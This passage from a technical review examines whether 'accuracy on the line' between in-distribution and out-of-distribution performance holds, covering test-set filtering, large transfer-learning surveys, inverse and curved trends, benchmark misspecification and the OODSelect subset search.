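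Two findings come closer to robustness without pretraining. Andreassen and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from random weights on only the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images, and its effective robustness on CIFAR-10.1 was higher than with 5,000 random images. However, its ID accuracy was lower, and starting with all the images and phasing out the easy ones did not produce a model with both the robustness and the higher accuracy. CIFAR-10.1 may also contain more hard images than CIFAR-10, in which case the selection made the training set more like the test set. Naganuma and colleagues, who also trained from scratch, found that momentum SGD led Adam by 2.2 points on the Backgrounds Challenge, a much smaller gap than fine-tuning choices produce.

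## Whether the line depends on the test sets and models chosen

Effective robustness is a model's distance from a trend line, and researchers choose the test examples and models used to fit that line. Several groups argue that these selections partly produce the line. If so, the surveys may understate how much training choices matter, because they mostly covered test sets and models for which training choices matter least.

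### A test set filtered against one network

ImageNet-A is a clear example of how the way a test set is built can change the shape of the trend. Its makers downloaded labelled pictures from Flickr, DuckDuckGo, iNaturalist and other sites, and kept only those that a ResNet-50 got wrong. The set covers 200 classes, so random guessing scores 0.5%. When Taori and colleagues plotted their models on it, the points formed a bent curve, which they call a knee, and they had to fit two lines that meet at the ResNet-50's accuracy. Models that are less accurate than the ResNet-50 on ImageNet score close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above that accuracy, each additional point on ImageNet comes with at least eight points on ImageNet-A.

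The filter could produce this bend without any help from the pictures themselves, because image classifiers tend to fail on the same pictures. As an invented example, suppose that each model gets right everything that weaker models get right, and that the filtering network labels 87.5% of the candidate pictures correctly. The filter leaves the other 12.5%. Every weaker model now scores zero, while a model that was right on 88.5% of the candidates scores 8%. The slope jumps from zero to eight at the filtering network. (The 87.5% is chosen to match the observed slope, and real models are not perfectly ordered.)

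A single straight line through such a curve would give the strongest ordinary models a positive $\rho$ just because they are much better than the network that filtered the set. The same thing happened with Swag, a language test of common sense about everyday situations, whose questions were also filtered against existing models. At publication, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later BERT, a new model, scored 86%. Taori and colleagues conclude that filtering can produce a test that is hard only for a particular class of models.

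### A survey of 172 dataset pairs

Most shifted test sets have no such filter. *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest study of them. It grouped 36 image datasets into ten tasks, formed 172 pairs of ID and OOD data, and fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks from nine architectures, all pretrained on ImageNet. The runs varied in whether they trained the whole network or only the last layer, and in whether they used all the training data or just 100 or 10 images per class.

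They found four typical patterns when they plotted OOD against ID accuracy:

- a rising line, as in the earlier surveys;
- a vertical strip, in which models with nearly the same ID accuracy (usually close to 100%) differ widely in OOD accuracy;
- a flat line near zero, where nothing the models learned carries over;
- a cloud with no clear trend.

The rising line appeared on only some of the pairs. Wenzel and colleagues argue that if the vertical strips just reflected ID test sets too easy to tell good networks from bad ones, the same networks should come out best under every shift. The order instead looked largely random from pair to pair.

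They never saw better ID accuracy systematically go with worse OOD accuracy, and ID accuracy predicted OOD accuracy better than anything else they could measure on ID data. They therefore advise people who want robust models to concentrate on ID accuracy.

Their averages by architecture mostly fit that advice. DeiT, a vision transformer, had the lowest error on both kinds of data (10.1% ID and 36.4% OOD), DenseNet had the highest (14.5% and 44.3%), and the architectures in between ranked nearly the same on both. In the one exception, ViT-B, another vision transformer, and a ResNet-50 both had 12.4% ID error but had OOD errors of 38.4% and 40.6%. That looks like about two points of effective robustness from a change of architecture, but ViT-B was also pretrained on the larger, 21,000-class ImageNet, which could explain the difference. Wenzel and colleagues warn that differences in pretraining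 confound all their comparisons between architectures.

### Inverse trends

Teney, Oh and colleagues found the missing fifth pattern, an inverse correlation between ID and OOD accuracy, in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022). Their main example is Camelyon17, the tumour task on which the 2021 survey had found no clean line. They took ten DenseNets that differed only in their random seed, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer for one to ten epochs with ten new seeds each, which gave 1,000 models. The new seeds made little difference, but the number of epochs mattered. Among models built on the same DenseNet, those with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy. However, the range of ID accuracies was narrow, and some of the patterns are visible only in enlarged plots.

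To cover a wider range, the team trained 24 last layers at a time with an additional penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{diversity}} = \sum_{x}\sum_{i<j} \nabla_h g_i(h)\cdot\nabla_h g_j(h).$$

Here $h$ is the frozen network's features for the training image $x$, and $g_i$ is the $i$-th of the 24 last layers. Each gradient shows which features most affect that layer's top score, so the penalty pushes the layers to rely on different features. Among the resulting 24,000 models, OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell. Sanyal and colleagues had to add label noise to get a falling trend, but here it appeared with the ordinary labels.

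Teney and colleagues explain it with a regression model in which some features predict the target equally well everywhere and others only in the training environment. A small version with invented numbers gives both halves of the pattern. Let the target be $y = x + \varepsilon$, where $x$ is a reliable feature and $\varepsilon$ is noise with variance 1. The model also sees a shortcut $z = y + n$, where $n$ is noise with variance $v$. If it predicts $x + w(z - x)$, then $w$ is its reliance on the shortcut, and its average squared error is

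$$(1-w)^2 + w^2 v.$$

On ID data $v = 0.25$. A mild shift doubles it to 0.5, and a severe shift raises it to 4.

| Reliance on the shortcut, $w$ | ID error | OOD error, mild shift | OOD error, severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 2.60 |

Under the severe shift, a little reliance on the shortcut lowers both errors, and more of it lowers only the ID error. Under the mild shift, ID and OOD performance are positively related across the same four models. The model with the lowest possible ID error ($w = 0.8$) therefore has the lowest OOD error of the four under the mild shift, but by far the highest under the severe shift.

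Teney and colleagues also tested five other datasets and found inverse patterns, to different extents, on four. These tests used standard training and four common variations, such as class balancing, without a diversity penalty. On Waterbirds, where the background usually matches the kind of bird, and on a collection of research papers that shifts over time, ID and OOD accuracy generally peaked at different epochs. There was also a tradeoff between ID and OOD accuracy across training methods.

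### Selecting models by ID accuracy

If such trade-offs exist on real data, Wenzel and colleagues should have found one in their survey of 31,000 networks. Teney and colleagues say they missed it because of the models they chose. Wenzel and colleagues first ran a large sweep over learning rates and numbers of epochs on a subset of their experiments, then kept four combinations that included the best performers for each architecture. Networks with near-best ID performance form a thin vertical slice of the plot. In the table above, keeping only models with an ID error below 0.25 would leave only those near $w = 0.8$ and exclude the models with better OOD performance.

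The team showed the effect on their own Camelyon17 models. They discarded the diverse models, kept only the standard ones trained for exactly ten epochs, and plotted all ten DenseNets together. The falling trends disappeared, leaving a vertical strip like the ones in the survey. Combining the DenseNets matters because each has its own overall level of OOD accuracy, and these differences hide the smaller trend within each network.

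The same criticism applies to any benchmark that tunes all methods for ID accuracy before comparing them, since a method that gains OOD accuracy by giving up some ID accuracy can't win. This does not fully explain why special training objectives did so poorly in DomainBed, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found no substantial gain even when they chose settings by accuracy on the test domain.

Teney and colleagues show that inverse trends occur on real data, but they say it is hard to estimate how often. Their clearest pattern comes from linear layers trained on frozen features, with a penalty not used in ordinary training, on a dataset that never had a clean line. The results on the other datasets are closer to normal practice and matter more for anyone choosing when to stop training. Even on those datasets, finding the best stopping point requires labelled OOD data.

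### Curved trends between subpopulations

In a subpopulation shift, the training and test data contain the same groups in different proportions. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, trained 500 models on each of six image datasets. They varied the architecture, learning rate, batch size and number of epochs over the ranges that AutoGluon, an automated machine-learning library, searches. Typically, 90% of the training data came from a majority group and 10% from a minority group, while the OOD test set had equal shares. If $M$ and $m$ are a model's accuracies on the majority and the minority, then

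$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ID}} = 0.9M + 0.1m, \qquad \mathrm{acc}_{\text{OOD}} = 0.5M + 0.5m.$$

Plotting $m$ against $M$ gave a curve that Liang and colleagues call a moon shape. In three of the datasets, a spurious correlation links the group to the label; for example, most cats are indoors and most dogs outdoors. The other three have a rare group but no such correlation. On the probit scale, the trend became straight for the datasets without the correlation and stayed curved for those with it.

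A controlled experiment suggests that the link is a cause of the bend in the curve. The team used CIFAR-10 pictures of birds, planes, cars and horses, and the task was to tell things that fly from things that stay on land. The training set always had 10,000 pictures, split evenly between the two labels, with 6,000 of vehicles and 4,000 of animals. The team changed only how often vehicles went with one label. The curve bent more as that association grew stronger.

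On part of the curve, minority accuracy falls as majority accuracy rises. In an invented example, one model gets 90% on the majority and 40% on the minority, and another gets 95% and 30%. The second model has higher ID accuracy (88.5% versus 85%) but lower OOD accuracy (62.5% versus 65%), so someone selecting by ID accuracy would choose the model that does worse OOD.

To judge the effect of training choices, how closely models follow the curve matters as much as its shape. On MetaShift, the cats-and-dogs dataset, models with different architectures, hyperparameters and training lengths all fell on the same moon-shaped curve. Models trained with IRM, Group DRO and V-REx instead of ERM also formed a moon shape. Models therefore follow the curve much as they follow the line on CIFAR-10.2. Moving along the curve can help or hurt the minority, depending on where a model starts.

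Liang and colleagues point out that models need not lie on the curve, since random mixtures of two models would lie off it. Spurious correlations also make the label-free estimates of Baek and colleagues too high, because models that share a shortcut make the same mistakes and so agree more often than their accuracy warrants. Without a spurious correlation, agreement and accuracy matched almost perfectly.

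### Benchmarks that may not test shortcuts

Researchers use domain-generalization datasets to test whether models rely on shortcuts that fail elsewhere. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that a dataset where the line appears probably contains no shift that makes shortcuts hurt OOD accuracy, and they call such a dataset misspecified for this purpose. If it did contain such a shift, the models that exploit shortcuts best would have high ID and low OOD accuracy, and the positive trend would break down.

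Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article about the work, describes a 2019 study of a model trained to detect collapsed lungs in medical images. Many of the images of collapsed lungs showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube does well on similar data but misses untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. A test set in which treated patients are as common as in the training data would not reveal this failure.

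An earlier workshop paper on the same argument, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), states that for a dataset to expose a model that relies on a shortcut, the non-causal correlation with the label must either reverse or become sufficiently noisier between ID and OOD data. In the regression table, doubling the shortcut's noise is not enough to change the ranking of the four models, but increasing it sixteenfold puts the best ID model last. The correlation reverses in Colored MNIST, which may be why IRM's one clear win in DomainBed came there.

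This argument could explain why ERM performs so well. ERM uses every correlation in the training data, and if all of them still help on the test set, a method that discards some has nothing to gain. Salaudeen and colleagues audited the leading OOD datasets and found that most still showed the line. They recommend that researchers prefer datasets without the line, look for natural interventions such as a pandemic when building new datasets, and avoid averaging results over datasets that behave differently.

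A shift that penalizes reliance on shortcuts removes the line, but other things, such as a repetitive test set, can also weaken it. A missing line is therefore a reason to examine a benchmark, but it doesn't establish that the benchmark tests for shortcuts. Whether a benchmark is "misspecified" also depends on what it is used for. The line on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2 is a correct finding about mild shifts, but it doesn't show that a model is safe from shortcuts in a hospital.

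### Searching a test set for a reversed trend

Models' accuracies can follow the line on a test set as a whole even when the set contains many examples on which models with higher ID accuracy do worse. Teney and colleagues mention an early case called CIFAR-10-Neg, a subset of CIFAR pictures on which accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a general search method called OODSelect.

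They first train hundreds or thousands of models on the same ID data and record, for each model and each OOD example, whether the answer is right. A vector $s$ marks the examples to keep, and $S$ is the number wanted. The method looks for the $s$ that minimizes

$$\mathrm{corr}\left(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ID}},\ \mathrm{acc}^{s}_{\text{OOD}}\right) + \lambda\left(S - \|s\|_1\right)^2,$$

where the correlation is taken across models, on the probit scale, and $\mathrm{acc}^{s}_{\text{OOD}}$ is accuracy on the kept examples alone. The second term holds the subset near the wanted size. Choosing whole examples is too hard to solve exactly, so the method lets each entry of $s$ vary between 0 and 1 and adjusts all of them by gradient descent.

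A search through tens of thousands of examples could easily find a subset that reverses the trend by chance for the particular models used. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore ran their search on 60% of the models, used another 20% to choose the configuration, and measured the correlation on the remaining 20%. For each dataset, the table gives the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

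| Dataset | OOD examples | Largest reversed subset | Share of the OOD set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, new hospital | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS, photographs from another collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita, new camera trap | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
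| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

In the X-ray task, a model decides whether a picture shows any abnormality. The training pictures come from four datasets, and the OOD pictures come from another hospital's collection. Across models, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy is 0.86 on the full OOD set and −0.60 on the 55,000 selected pictures. (The paper's detailed results give −0.46 for a subset of that size, with a standard error of 0.14.) On PACS, the reversal occurs only on about 250 sketches. In the preprint's abstract, Salaudeen and colleagues say the positive trend is "often" an artifact of aggregation. In the conference version, they say it "can be" one, which fits this range of results better.

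### Whether a chosen subset proves a hidden failure

Since the method picks examples for the very property it then reports, the controls carry most of the argument. Salaudeen and colleagues compared each subset with a random one and with the examples that the most models got wrong, at the same sizes. These are the correlations for the X-rays:

| Size of subset | OODSelect | Random | Most often misclassified |
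|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.93 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| 10,000 | −0.99 | 0.84 | −0.37 |
| 30,000 | −0.99 | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| 50,000 | −0.83 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 55,000 | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 60,000 | −0.02 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

Random subsets keep the positive trend, so using fewer examples does not reverse it. Selecting the hardest examples does not reproduce the reversal either, which suggests that OODSelect finds more than difficult or wrongly labelled examples. The paper's description of the correlation on the hardest examples as close to zero is only roughly true, since at 7,500 examples the correlation is −0.44 for the X-rays and 0.95 for CivilComments.

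Other checks supported the method. The reversal on the X-rays weakened but persisted when the search and the testing used models from different architecture families, such as ResNets and vision transformers. Subsets of different sizes overlapped more than expected by chance. Picking the OOD examples farthest from the training data, as measured by CLIP's features, often left the correlation positive, so unusual-looking images don't explain the effect.

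These results make chance an unlikely explanation, at least for the X-rays. They are weaker evidence that shortcuts are the cause. The sources of the X-rays differ in annotation guidelines as well as in scanners and patients. If the new hospital labels borderline pictures differently, a model that has better learned the training hospitals' conventions will get more of them wrong, even if it uses no shortcut. Labelling errors would also make better models score worse on the affected pictures. But Salaudeen and colleagues found that zero-shot vision-language models, which had no training on the task, showed strongly positive correlations on the selected examples (0.94 for the X-rays). If the labels were simply wrong, the better zero-shot models should have done worse on those examples too. A difference in conventions could still explain both results.

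The selected examples also have fairly little in common. In the X-ray subset, 68% of the images are labeled "Pleural Other" (a condition of the lining around the lungs), compared with 61% of the full OOD set, and there are statistically significant differences by sex and race. It is harder to tell what the selected examples share in datasets without such records. The team had AI models describe how the selected images differ from the rest, and one description for VLCS, a set of ordinary photographs, was "x-ray or radiographic". The team acknowledges that this approach did not give consistent results.

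The correlation also doesn't measure how much accuracy differs between models. In an invented example, one model has 75% ID accuracy, 70% on the selected 77% of the pictures and 50% on the rest, for 65.4% overall. Another has 85% ID accuracy, 68% on the selected pictures and 75% on the rest, for 69.6% overall. Across many models like these, the correlation on the selected pictures could be close to −1, even though the second model is only two points worse on them and 25 points better on the rest. A hospital would want to know how large the loss is and which patients it affects.

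The correlations near −0.99 mean that the models still lie almost on one line, now sloping down, even though Salaudeen and colleagues varied architecture, pretraining and hyperparameters across 1,800 models. On those images, training choices that raise ID accuracy lower OOD accuracy, but they hardly move a model off the line.

### From one shifted test set to another

If effective robustness were a general quality of a model, a model that showed it on one shifted test set would tend to show it on others. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, a December 2025 study, tests this on language models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers fine-tuned openly available models from the OPT and OLMo2 families, with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters, on at most 128 examples from SNLI or MNLI, and tested checkpoints throughout training on seven other datasets. They then removed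 the part of each score that in-domain performance predicts and correlated what remained between pairs of test sets.

There was no general pattern. The same two test sets could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and neither larger models nor a different training set made the correlations stronger. The scores of the largest models after training on SNLI, each at its best in-domain checkpoint, show how uneven the results are.

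| Test set | OPT, 30 billion parameters | OLMo2, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-domain) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail (science questions) | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| HANS (built to expose superficial cues) | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| WNLI | 52.0% | 73.9% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

Chance accuracy is 50% on every test set. OPT leads by 16 points on SciTail and trails by 20 on PAWS, so which model appears to generalize better depends on which of the two sets is used. The study covers one kind of task, with three runs per setting. Fine-tuning on 128 examples is noisy, and that noise alone pulls correlations between residuals towards zero. The study also could not determine whether the models had seen the test sets in pretraining.

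Wenzel and colleagues got a more encouraging result with images. Accuracy on other OOD datasets for the same task predicted OOD accuracy better than ID accuracy did, and it remained predictive after they corrected for ID accuracy. They compared different networks, some of which may have better features for a task, whereas the language study compared checkpoints from a single training run. Robustness might therefore carry over between test sets when it comes from a better starting network, and much less when it comes from stopping training at a checkpoint that happens to be robust. In the image survey, though, robustness to the usual ImageNet shifts barely helped predict robustness after fine-tuning on another task, beyond what ImageNet accuracy already predicted.
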